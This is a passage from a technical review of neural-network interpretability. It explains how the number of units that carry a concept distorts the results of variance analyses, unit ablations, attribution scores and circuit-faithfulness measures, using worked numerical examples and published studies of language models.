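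The choice of layer mattered even more in transformers that classified strings of nested brackets. The type of the first bracket explained the most variance near the output, as one would expect if simple concepts dominate. But the maximum nesting depth, a much more complex property, explained the most at the end of the part that reads the input.

A concept's footprint also depends on what else the network has to learn. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on four concepts of varying difficulty, adding easy concepts reduced the share of variance that the others explained, while adding hard concepts tended to increase the shares of the simpler ones. Language models learn far more than four concepts, which makes it hard to predict a concept's footprint from its difficulty alone.

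### When the hard concept has the larger footprint

Simple concepts do not always explain the most variance. Lampinen and colleagues trained image classifiers to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Colour was the easiest to learn, since any single pixel of the object reveals it, and shape was the hardest. Colour explained the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, but shape explained the most in ResNets, whose layers add their output to their input instead of replacing it. Colour briefly explained the most variance at the start of ResNet training, before shape overtook it.

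The researchers suggest that these added connections may strengthen concepts that draw on a large area of the image. But fully connected networks with similar connections still represented easy concepts more strongly. The ResNet result was also fragile. Adding two irrelevant objects to each image made colour and texture explain more variance than shape, even though the network only had to classify the original object.

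The other main exception involves dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. Without dropout, fully connected networks showed the usual gap under every optimiser tested. With moderate dropout, the hard concept ended up with a slightly larger footprint than the easy one under Adam, a popular optimiser, but the easy concept kept the larger footprint under plain gradient descent. The reversal appeared only once training had fully converged. The easy concept still dominated when the network already got the hard one right on over 90% of new examples. Transformers on the letter task showed a consistent gap with or without dropout, and developers rarely train large models to full convergence. Lampinen and colleagues therefore expect large models to behave more like the networks that had not yet converged.

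Other details of training changed the size of the gap but not its direction. Deeper networks and networks that started from smaller random weights had larger gaps, while width made little difference.

### Evidence from language models

The best evidence that learning order could matter in language models comes from studies of what they learn first. According to *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on training, the predictions of models of different sizes and architectures first track how common single tokens are, then pairs, then triples. If early learning enlarges a concept's footprint in these models too, simple word statistics should have larger footprints than concepts that depend on long stretches of text. However, this evidence is about the models' predictions and doesn't measure the size of their internal representations.

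In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) tested what determines the footprint of one concept, the language of a text. They trained transformers of about two million parameters on invented facts, such as a person's city of birth, in two artificial languages. The languages shared names, cities and years but no other words. Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. Every model could recall facts in the language it had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. The models that did badly represented the same fact separately in the two languages.

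They hypothesised that language has a large footprint when it helps to predict the answer and is easy to recognise. To vary how much it helped, they took a data set in which some cities and years were more common in one language and added a fixed set of new facts. In one version, they placed the new facts so that each answer became equally common in both languages. In the other, they added each of the same facts to whichever language already mentioned its answer more often. The models trained on this second, unbalanced version were consistently the worst at recalling facts across languages, and their representations were more separated by language.

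To make language harder to recognise, Blum and colleagues split the text into characters instead of words. A single word had been enough to identify the language, but now the model had to combine many characters. They report that the results supported both parts of the hypothesis. They inferred the footprint from accuracy and the similarity of representations, and did not measure how much variance language explained. Still, the experiment uses a language-modelling task, directly changes the causes of a concept's footprint, and shows that the footprint can affect what a model can do.

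The evidence from larger models is about frequency in the pretraining data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied three open models with one to seven billion parameters. For 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, they tested whether a single linear formula could turn the model's representation of the country into its representation of the capital. To score a formula, they used it to edit the representation of one country and counted how often the model then named another country's capital.

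The score correlated at 0.82 with how often the two terms of a relation appeared together in the training data. It was consistently above 0.9 once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the two OLMo models, whose earlier checkpoints the researchers could examine, this held whether the threshold was reached early or late in training.

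This is good evidence that frequency affects the form of a representation, but weaker evidence that it affects the size. Merullo and colleagues did not change how often any relation appeared, so common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as being simpler. When a linear formula fits a relation poorly, the model may also be computing that relation nonlinearly, with as many units as it would use for any other. The researchers leave open whether linear representations are more prevalent for common concepts or just easier for current methods to find.

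### Whether "bias" is the right word

Calling these differences a bias suggests that the two concepts should have equal footprints. Lampinen and colleagues' argument for this depends on defining a concept's computational role as what the network does with the concept's value after computing it. By that definition, the easy and hard concepts have the same role, since each determines one output. But the network needs much more computation for the hard one, and Lampinen and colleagues accept that someone could reasonably count this computation as part of its role. They think this would change the terminology but not the findings.

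Lampinen and colleagues also object in their later paper that differences in footprint reflect real differences between the concepts and have real effects. For example, they affect how large a change to the activations is needed to alter the network's answer. They also affect later learning. In the earlier paper, the researchers trained new classifiers on the network's representations to predict a label that the easy and hard concepts predicted equally well. When both concepts were strongly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one.

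Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this objection, but say they are concerned with bias in the conclusions researchers draw. An analysis that treats variance as a measure of importance will rank the easy concept far above the hard one, even though the network's outputs are equally accurate for both.

This seems right, but how misleading the ranking is depends on why the footprints differ. If a concept is small because it does little to reduce the training loss, its size indicates how useful it was in training. That may not be the kind of importance an auditor cares about, since a behaviour that is very rare in the training data could still do a lot of harm. If the concept looks small because the regression leaves out the intermediate steps, a better measurement could correct the error.

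The word "bias" is most justified when learning order causes the difference in footprint. The networks in the training-order experiment computed the same two concepts equally well, but the gap in variance between the concepts was larger in networks that had learned the easy one first. A researcher who compared the finished networks by variance would conclude that the hard concept mattered more in some than in others, when the difference came from the order in which they had learned the concepts.

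## How footprint changes the result of removing units

When a researcher removes units to measure how much a concept matters, the result depends on how many units they remove and what they compare the loss with. We can show this with a small made-up example, where we set in advance how much the concept matters.

### Equal contributions, unequal losses

Suppose a network's score on a task is the sum of what its 2,000 units contribute. Concept A has 4 units that contribute 1.0 each, and concept B has 100 units that contribute 0.04 each. (These are not the A and B used earlier to compare measures of size.) Both concepts contribute 4 in total, so they matter equally to the output.

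| What the researcher removes | Units removed for A | Units removed for B | Share of A's contribution lost | Share of B's contribution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4 units | 4 | 4 | 100% | 4% |
| Top 50 units | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| Half of the concept's carriers | 2 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| All of the concept's carriers | 4 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

The simplest design removes the same number of units for every concept. Removing four units lowers A by 4 points and B by 0.16, so A seems to matter 25 times as much. Removing 50 units narrows the gap to a factor of two, and the gap closes only at 100.

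Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons that help Meta's language model Llama-3-8B predict nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. On each input, they scored every neuron's responsibility for the predicted word and kept the top 5% in each layer. For each word class, they then selected the 100 neurons per layer that made the top 5% most often. This gave every class 3,200 neurons across the model's 32 layers, however many it depends on. They dropped neurons with no statistically significant link to word class, then compared disabling the rest with disabling random neurons. This comparison can show that the chosen neurons matter more than random ones. But if disabling the noun neurons did more damage than disabling the adverb neurons, the reason might just be that 100 neurons per layer cover more of the noun representation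 than of the adverb representation.

Removing a fixed fraction of a network's units, such as the top 5%, differs from removing a fixed number only when the researcher compares networks of different sizes. In the example, 5% is 100 units, which is enough for both concepts, but 1% is 20 units, which covers all of A and a fifth of B.

Removing a fixed fraction of each concept's carriers treats A and B equally, but only because the carriers within each concept contribute equally. If one of A's carriers contributed 3.4 points and the other three 0.2 each, removing the top half would cut A by 3.6 points and B by only 2. This design is therefore biased towards concepts that depend heavily on a few of their carriers.

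Removing all of a concept's carriers lowers the result by 4 points for both A and B, however unevenly the units contribute. The difficulty is finding them all. Suppose the researcher estimates each unit's contribution with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.04. A's units contribute far more than this, so the researcher finds all four. B's units each contribute only one standard deviation, and some of the 1,900 other units will have higher estimates by chance. The 100 highest estimates would include only about 23 of B's units, so removing those 100 units would take away less than a quarter of B's contribution.

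### Subtracting the damage that any removal does

Removing any units does some general damage. To correct for this, a researcher can subtract the damage done by removing a random set of the same size, called a size-matched control. If removing a random unit does 0.01 damage on average, the control value is 0.04 for A's 4 units and 1.00 for B's 100. Removing either full set did the same damage, 4, but the excess over the control is 3.96 for A and 3.00 for B.

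Whether this gap is an error depends on what B's units do. If each contributes 0.03 through B and, like any other unit, 0.01 through unrelated work, then B's real contribution is 3, and the control corrects a figure that was too high. But if B's units only carry B, the control subtracts a point for unrelated work they don't do, which makes B look less important than it is.

The units that carry a concept may have more unrelated functions than an average unit, in which case the random control subtracts too little general damage. When Wilam ranked OpenCoder's neurons by how many Python constructs they carried, carriers of the "for" loop were up to five times as common near the top as they would be if spread evenly. A random set contains fewer of these widely shared neurons. The more of them carry a concept, the more general damage the researcher will mistake for the concept's own effect.

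How the researcher states the comparison can also widen the gap. As a ratio, A's loss is 100 times that of its control and B's is 4 times. Researchers also commonly divide the excess by the spread of the results from the random sets. If the cost of removing single random units has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the costs add up, A's excess is 99 standard deviations and B's is 15. Both scores correctly show that A's effect is easier to tell from chance, but they are weak evidence of which concept contributes more.

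It is also a simplification to assume that each random unit removed does the same damage. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, removed increasingly large random sets of neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. They count each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and perplexity on web text. The last column of the table shows the rise in loss, in nats, calculated from their perplexities. A rise of one nat divides the probability that the model typically gives the correct next token by about 2.7.

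| Random neurons removed | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity | Rise in loss per 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.3% | 11.8 | – |
| 1,408 | 70.5% | 12.0 | 0.012 |
| 4,288 | 69.8% | 12.3 | 0.010 |
| 14,272 | 49.7% | 19.0 | 0.034 |
| 43,136 | 21.4% | 142 | 0.058 |
| 144,064 | 0% | 7,910 | 0.045 |

Removing the set of 43,136 neurons does about five times as much damage per neuron as removing the two smallest sets. A researcher who measured the damage from small random sets and scaled it up would therefore subtract far too little for a many-unit concept. Using random sets as large as the concept's own set avoids this error, but a model missing 43,000 neurons barely works, so it is hard to say what losing one more concept would do.

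### When the remaining units are enough

So far, every missing unit has lowered the score, but the part of the network that uses a concept may not need the whole signal. Suppose it works perfectly as long as at least half the signal is left, and fails completely below that. Removing two of A's units or 50 of B's then has no effect on the score, but removing one more from either causes complete failure.

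With any budget from 3 to 50 units, the researcher will conclude that A is essential and that B does nothing. With a budget of one or two, neither concept will seem to matter. Removing half of each concept's carriers affects neither concept, and removing all of them breaks both, so those two designs treat the concepts equally.

Single-unit tests can be badly misleading. In Oskin's language model, removing any one of the units that respond when two conditions hold together changed the loss by about zero, but removing all of them at once raised it by 0.65 nats. Adding up the single-unit effects would have missed nearly all of that increase.

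This result could arise because many units carry copies of the same signal, or because each carries a small part of a signal that no single unit contains. The first layer of Oskin's model has the copies described earlier. In the deep layers, each signal drew on about 15 to 40 units, and the best single unit matched it only loosely, with a correlation of 0.4 to 0.7. One such signal, which marked the boundaries of clauses and sentences, was spread over 21 units. Yet a single unit in the same layers could detect a newline perfectly. An auditor who removed one unit at a time would get roughly the same result for all of these.

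In these cases, the remaining units behave as before and happen to be enough. In self-repair, units in later layers respond to the removal by changing their behaviour, which restores part of the output. The effect on a comparison depends on how the repair works. If later units can restore up to 1.5 points, removing the top four units makes A lose 2.5 points instead of 4, and B lose nothing instead of 0.16. If they instead restore 60% of any loss, A loses 1.6 and B loses 0.064, so A still looks 25 times as important. A fixed budget is therefore even more unfair to B when the amount of repair is capped, but not when repair is proportional to the damage.

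An ordinary ablation measures only the loss that remains after any repair by later units. To measure the repair, a researcher could repeat the ablation while holding all later units at their values from the normal run. If the loss is larger this time, later units had been compensating. Without this comparison, a small effect for a many-unit concept could mean that too few units were removed, the remaining units were sufficient, later layers repaired the damage, or the concept wasn't important.

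### Removing the carriers of Python constructs

To test directly whether footprint affects ablation results, a researcher would vary the number of units that carry a concept without changing the concept's role in the output. The networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained on an easy and a hard concept would suit this test. The experiments on language models are less direct.

Wilam set the carriers of 16 Python constructs in OpenCoder to zero. The grammar of these constructs restricts what comes next (for example, a colon must follow "for x in y"), and Wilam measured the rise in loss at the restricted positions. The main comparison, made at three points in training, was with the average rise from zeroing 200 random sets of the same size.

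| Training so far | Median extra loss, in nats (95% interval) | Constructs above the random average | Constructs above all of 320 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion tokens | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.14) | 12 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| 83.9 billion tokens | 0.25 (0.03 to 0.66) | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 2.03 trillion tokens | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

An extra loss of 0.40 nats cuts the probability of the correct token by about a third. The extra loss was far larger for some constructs, including "lambda", which defines a short function (4.99 nats), and "try", which introduces code that may fail (5.95 nats). For "try", the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 92%, which fell to well under 1% without the carriers.

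Every carrier set in this experiment is the same size, which makes the controls fairer because any two constructs lose the same number of units. But they don't lose the same share of their representations. The "for" loop's response is more diffuse than a typical construct's, so the loop keeps more of its representation after the removal. Checking whether the more concentrated constructs lose more would be an easy first test of the effect of footprint, although 16 constructs that differ in many other ways could give only weak evidence.

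The results also depend on how the researcher chooses the carriers. When Wilam scaled each neuron's response by a single spread, instead of one for each kind of position, the median extra loss at the end of training was 0.73 nats instead of 0.40, and at the first checkpoint it was three times as large. Wilam attributes this to the coarser scale, which includes neurons that are highly active only because of where the construct appears, and removing highly active neurons does more damage. The sets were the same size under both scales, so matching the number of units did not remove this effect. Matching the strength of their activity is a separate precaution.

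### A few neurons with very large effects

A few of Wilam's random sets did much more damage than the rest, apparently because they included neurons the model depends on heavily. The spread grew as Wilam drew more random sets, so dividing by it gave no stable answer. The table therefore counts how many constructs beat every random set. By this stricter test, only half of the constructs have a clear effect of their own at the end of training, even though the effect across all 16 is well established.

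Ji and colleagues looked for neurons that were among the most active in their part of the network on all four of a set of prompts, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a question in Chinese. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found 90 out of about 1.25 million. Setting these to zero reduced the model's score on four benchmarks to zero and raised its perplexity on web text from 12 to 522. Removing 90 random neurons lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point.

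This result shows that the number of units in a set is a very poor predictor of how much damage removing them will do. It doesn't compare footprints, because the 90 critical neurons are active on all kinds of text and don't represent a particular concept. The result may also explain why controls for many-unit concepts are so erratic. A random set of 90 neurons has less than a 1% chance of including any of the critical 90, whereas a random 5% of the network would include four or five on average. Ji and colleagues removed the 90 together, so we don't know how much damage removing four or five would do.

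The size of the effect also depends on the output measured. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, removing 126 such neurons again reduced all four benchmark scores to zero, but perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. Removing a random set of the same size raised it to 17.2. Judged by perplexity alone, the effect would seem modest.

### Carriers that change during training

An ablation also depends on an up-to-date list of carriers. In the companion paper, Wilam tracked the carrier sets through training and found that none of the 169 constructs settled on a fixed set. By the end of training, only 14% of the neurons that had carried a construct at 84 billion tokens were still in its set.

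Removing these old sets from the finished model did a median of 0.14 nats more damage than removing random ones, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42. This was 0.28 nats less than the damage from removing the current sets. Wilam concludes that the current carriers perform the function and that the old sets no longer do. This is true of the typical construct, but perhaps not of all. For 4 of the 14 constructs with an old set to test, removing it did more damage than removing any of the 320 random sets, which would almost never happen by chance. The few neurons that remained in the current set may be enough to explain this.

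Meanwhile, after 84 billion tokens, the loss at positions where the grammar restricts the next token was flat in 20 of the 24 series that Wilam tracked. The median increase in loss from removing the current carriers still rose from 0.25 to 0.40 nats, but the intervals overlap so much that this rise is uncertain. The rise from the first checkpoint is easier to believe, and Wilam interprets it as growing reliance on the carriers. In terms of the example, it could also mean that a fixed-size set came to cover more of what the model uses.

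The changes in membership also make it harder to identify a construct's full set of neurons. Of the neurons that left a carrier set between two checkpoints, 57% later returned, compared with 17% of similar neurons that had also been outside the set. A third of those that left were still among the 10% with the largest responses. Wilam describes this as a lasting pool of neurons that can carry the construct, from which training keeps drawing different samples. If so, a list made at one checkpoint would understate how many neurons can carry the construct. This would be true of both few-unit and many-unit concepts if their pools behave the same way.

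### Comparing larger and smaller sets

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) plots the size of a group of latents against the effect of removing it. The latents come from sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Deng, Hu and colleagues linked latents in neighbouring layers whose activations rose and fell together over a prompt, left out those that are active in many contexts, and called each linked group a component. They then removed one component at a time and measured how much the next-token probabilities shifted.

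Two or three components usually had much larger effects than the rest. When the prompt asked for a translation of "love", the three most influential components corresponded to the word or to the target language. The plot shows how many latents each component contains, but the main text gives no correlation between this number and the effect. A correlation would be hard to interpret because each component represents something different, and there is no reason to expect them to have equal roles. The number of latents also partly reflects the number of layers. A signal that the model passes through twenty layers will probably appear as at least twenty latents, even if it occupies only one dimension in each layer.

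Deng and colleagues also tried replacing one country with another by removing the latents for the country in the prompt and amplifying those for a different one. The model answered for the new country in 96% of cases when they used whole components, and in 83% when they used only the most influential latent for each country. They take the difference as evidence that the concepts are distributed over many latents. But one latent per country was enough in most cases, which suggests that these concepts are closer to A than to B when measured in latents.

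Their test of side effects shows why experiments should control for the size of the removed set. After they removed components for facts about countries, the model's accuracy was at least 93% on all three of their tasks. After they removed components for changing verbs, such as putting them into the past tense, accuracy fell to between 63% and 73%. Other tasks may depend on the verb components, or the researchers may have removed more latents, since they often had to combine several components to represent one verb or one change. Removing random sets of the same size would help separate these explanations.

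Training can also change how a network arranges its concepts. Oskin added a penalty for units that are active at the same time, and reports that a concept previously tangled up in 562 units became one unit that could be edited separately, with no loss in the model's overall quality. But Oskin also says that the penalty reorganises the circuit without compacting the concept, so it is unclear whether the concept's footprint shrank or the concept only became easier to isolate. The experiment therefore may not directly test how footprint changes the result of removing units.

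### Effects that shrink or reverse in larger models

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four language models with 0.4 million to 57 million parameters, not counting the embeddings that turn tokens into numbers. They looked for neurons that respond to a word's role in a sentence, such as the agent, who performs the action. They set the weights of the agent neurons to zero, then trained each model to answer questions about sentences and scored it on questions whose answer was the agent. From the smallest model to the largest, the score changed by −2.9, −1.9, +1.9 and +14.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

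The large gain at the end is weak evidence because each figure comes from a single training run and the largest model scored only 9.6 before the gain. The model is also trained after the removal, so it can learn to do without the missing neurons. The experiment therefore measures whether the neurons are necessary for learning the task, not how much a finished model uses them.

They repeated the test on GPT-2 and on Pythia, a family of open models, this time with five runs each and no retraining after the removal. Removing the agent neurons lowered the score by 9.4 points in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 0.8 points in the 355-million-parameter one. In Pythia, the drop shrank from 8.3 points at 70 million parameters to 1.5 at 160 million, and at 410 million the score rose by 0.5 points, which is well within the noise. Removing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect of removing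 agent neurons therefore shrinks to about zero as these models grow, but it does not clearly reverse.

Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that larger models represent the agent more redundantly or spread it over more of the network. If so, their result matches what the example predicts for a concept that changes from A to B. But the limit on how many neurons they selected can explain some of the result. They selected at most 20 per layer for all roles together, which is 3.9% of a layer in their smallest model and 0.65% in their largest. Even if the agent always took up the same fraction of a layer, the experiment would remove a smaller share of it in a larger model. Neither explanation fits the result for neurons that respond to when something happened. Removing those lowered the score by 0.5 points in the smaller version of GPT-2 and by 3.9 points in the larger one.

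For more direct evidence that the agent becomes more distributed, they removed whole attention and feed-forward layers one at a time and counted how many accounted for 80% of the total effect on agent questions. The number rose from 2.3 of 4 layers in their smallest model to 7.3 of 16 in their largest, and from 11.3 of 24 to 21.3 of 48 in GPT-2. But the share of layers fell from 58% to 46% in their models and from 47% to 44% in GPT-2. If every layer mattered equally, the share would be 80% in every model. By that measure, the agent is slightly more concentrated in the larger models.

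## How footprint changes attribution scores and circuits

Researchers must identify the units that carry a concept before they can remove them. Many give every unit an attribution score and select the units with the highest scores. The concept's footprint affects these scores too, and the size of the effect depends on the scoring formula and on how the units combine.

### Four ways to score a unit

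Suppose five units carry a concept and each has an activation of 1. The output is the sum of their activations, capped at 1, so any one of the five is enough to produce the full output. In the baseline, the concept is absent, and all five activations and the output are 0.

A unit's leave-one-out effect is the drop in output when only that unit is reset to its baseline. With any one unit reset, the sum is 4 and the output is still 1, so each unit scores 0.

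Gradient times activation is the slope-based attribution score described earlier, with a baseline of 0. The sum is far above the cap, so a small change in any unit doesn't change the output, which makes the slope and every score 0.

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, averages the slope over a gradual change from the baseline x′ to the actual activations x:

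IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As all five activations rise together, the slope is 1 until each reaches 0.2 and their sum hits the cap. After that, the slope is 0. The average slope is 0.2, so each unit scores 0.2.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the cost of a service among the people who share it. Here it switches the units on one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each unit the average amount it adds to the output:

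Shapleyᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

S ranges over all sets of the other units, and v(S) is the output with only the units in S switched on. When the five units are switched on one at a time, the first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the rest add nothing. Each unit comes first in a fifth of the possible orders, so each scores 0.2.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a two-unit version of this example to show that leave-one-out and gradients can miss units that clearly contribute. Leave-one-out overcounts when all five units are necessary, as when the output is the product of their activations. Setting any unit to 0 then makes the output 0, so each unit gets a score of 1, and the five scores add up to 5 for an output of 1.

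| How the output depends on the units | Leave-one-out | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, capped at 1 | 1 | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| Five units, sum capped at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Five units, each adding 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Five units, all necessary | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

(The single unit has no defined gradient because its activation is exactly at the cap, where the slope changes from 1 to 0.)

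The concept matters equally in all four rows. With leave-one-out, a unit in a five-unit concept can score anything from nothing to the full effect. The Shapley value always gives it a fifth. This follows from two properties that *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists as desirable. The scores should add up to the change in output, and units with the same role and the same activations should get the same score. Any method with both properties must give each of n interchangeable units 1/n of the effect. A low score is then correct for the unit, but it doesn't measure how much the concept matters.

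Integrated gradients is less dependable than it appears in the table. The score of 0.2 requires all five activations to rise together. If the five units are in different layers and the researcher varies one layer at a time, the sum rises only from 4 to 5, and every unit scores 0 again. The method can also divide credit strangely. If the output is the smaller of two activations, 2 and 1, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the second unit, while the Shapley value gives each unit half. But an exact Shapley value requires the output for every possible set of units, which is impractical for a model with 147,456 neurons.

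### What a cut-off removes

Adding up the scores of all five units would recover the concept's full effect, but researchers usually keep only the units that score above a cut-off, or the k units with the highest scores. A cut-off of 0.3 keeps the single carrier in the table and, under integrated gradients or the Shapley value, drops all five units of the other concepts. If n units share a concept's effect E equally, they pass a cut-off t only if E/n is greater than t. With a cut-off of 0.01, a concept with an effect of 1 disappears once it has 100 units. A top-k list works the same way, except that the cut-off depends on the scores of the other units.

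Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, use such a list to find the neurons for hate speech in a large version of GPT-2. They switch off one neuron at a time, measure how much the log-probabilities of a set of hateful words change, and keep the top 10. Because neurons might matter only as a group, they also cluster the neurons and switch off a whole cluster. But they choose the cluster with the highest average score per neuron, which still favours few-unit concepts. A cluster of 100 neurons that each score 0.04 has four times the total of a single neuron that scores 1, but a much lower average.

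Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that single-unit tests fail to find redundant causes, which could hide some kinds of concept more than others if networks encode them more redundantly. But Mueller also points out that effects in neural networks are often additive, in which case every unit has a measurable effect. This is a good reason to doubt that many units score exactly 0. However, a cut-off of 0.3 would still exclude five units that each add 0.2.

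### Estimates that ignore interactions

The scores discussed so far were correct for the method used, but the slope-based estimates that researchers use in large models can be wrong about the effect of changing even one unit.

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) compared such estimates with real interventions. They wanted to make Llama 3.2 3B translate English words into French without being asked. For each neuron, they calculated how much its average activation changed when the prompt included ten example translations, and multiplied this change by the slope of the correct word's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability). They then applied these changes to a random sample of the 16 neurons with the highest estimates. Some of the changes lowered the logit they were supposed to raise. Pairs of neurons in different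 layers also interacted, and the best intervention strength differed between the two.

Their appendix shows how an interaction can arise. Suppose a network copies its input x into two units and multiplies them, so the output is x². One intervention adds 1 to x before the copying, and the other adds 1 to one of the copies. When x is 1, the first intervention alone raises the output by 3 and the second alone raises it by 1, but together they raise it by 5. The slopes predict rises of 2 and 1, or 3 in total. This is 2 too low, by 1 because the output curves and by another 1 because the two changes multiply each other.

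Ernst and colleagues repeatedly recalculated the slopes and revised their choice of neurons and strengths to account for interactions. On six tasks with Qwen3-8B, average accuracy with 64 neurons was 53% without this revision and 87% with it. With as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, accuracy was 80% without revision and 89% with it. Errors in the estimates therefore seem to do more harm when fewer neurons are used. But some of the gain comes from setting the strengths individually, since all the neurons shared one scaling factor without revision.

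Interactions are not always so large. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz set 12 neurons to the activations they have when the model is asked only who the main character is, which usually changed the answer from Scar to Simba, and did the same for all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. The rescaled sum of the single-neuron effects accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted strongly. But a subset's effect was typically about 20% smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects, as one would expect if the neurons partly duplicate one another.

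### Measuring the size of a circuit

A circuit is a part of the network that researchers identify as performing a task. It consists of components, such as neurons or whole layers, or of the connections between them, which researchers call edges. To test a circuit, they ablate everything outside it and calculate its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (score of circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of full model − score with everything ablated)

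A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model. The completeness test does the reverse and ablates the circuit itself, which should destroy the performance.

In the ablation example, concepts A and B matter equally, but 4 of the network's 2,000 units carry A and 100 carry B. Suppose one task depends only on A, another depends only on B, and the researcher ranks the units perfectly.

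| Measure | Task that depends on A | Task that depends on B |
|---|---|---|
| Units needed for 90% faithfulness | 4 | 90 |
| Faithfulness with 10 units | 100% | 10% |
| Average faithfulness over all circuit sizes | 99.9% | 97.5% |

The number of units a circuit needs to reach a given faithfulness is a reasonable measure of footprint here. Faithfulness at a fixed circuit size is misleading, because it makes the explanation of B look poor when the circuit is only too small.

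The average in the last row comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. *MIB* tests circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network, and calculates the area under the faithfulness curve. A second score measures the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best. These scores let researchers compare methods without choosing a cut-off. They are much less useful for comparing concepts, because half of the average comes from circuits containing more than half of the network, where A and B look the same.

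The benchmark also includes random circuits of each size, which get between 0.68 and 0.75 on the second score. They would get 0.5 if faithfulness rose in proportion to size, so a random half of a network probably preserves much less than half of the performance.

A circuit can outperform a random circuit without carrying the concept. In a separate experiment on questions about capital cities, Yavuz found 12 neurons whose removal cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while removing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because their activations were nearly constant. The model needed something these neurons supplied, but it probably wasn't information about a particular capital.

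Mueller and colleagues also report that measuring the exact effect of each edge separately does not always produce the best circuits. In a network trained to contain a known circuit, ranking edges by their exact effects scored 0.28 at identifying the true edges, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Integrated gradients scored 0.81. The researchers used fewer examples for the exact method because it is slow, which may partly explain its low score. They also suggest that the separate effects of edges poorly predict the effect of ablating many edges together.

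A circuit's size, like other unit counts, depends on the choice of units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B. They needed about 100 times fewer units with the activations inside each feed-forward block than with the block's outputs. With a better attribution formula, they needed even fewer, about 200 neurons for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. A large circuit can therefore mean that the concept is spread out, that the units are badly chosen, or that the attribution formula ranks them poorly.

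*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable changes to the ablation method often change a circuit's faithfulness score significantly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on MIB in which some of the most effective entries combined several rankings or filtered out components with unstable contributions. Such a filter might remove interchangeable units, because each unit's contribution depends on which others are active.

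### When a circuit leaves out most of a concept

Searching for the smallest faithful circuit can make a many-unit concept look like a few-unit one. In the capped example, one unit is enough to reproduce the output, so the smallest circuit leaves out the other four. But a researcher would have to ablate all five to remove the concept. If the output instead requires all five units, the smallest faithful circuit contains all of them, and ablating any one destroys the output.

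*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls these arrangements OR and AND gates. Some methods start from a normal run and estimate the effect of corrupting one edge at a time. The paper shows that these methods miss every edge of an OR gate. Searches that remove edges one after another keep only some of the gate's edges, and the order of removal can affect which ones they keep.

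They add the reverse test, which starts from a corrupted run and restores one edge at a time. In the capped example, restoring any one unit brings back the whole output, so each unit scores 1. In GPT-2, adding this test produced circuits that were about as faithful as before for the same number of edges, but removing these circuits did more damage. The improvement was largest for the attribution method. The edges they classified as belonging to OR gates almost always came from components with the same function.

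If several parts of a network can do the same job, a search may find a different circuit each time. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested this by penalising a search for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. In GPT-2, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96 edges. Each circuit chose the right name every time with everything else set to zero. Twenty such searches produced circuits that together used 7,382 edges, of which only 11 appeared in all twenty.

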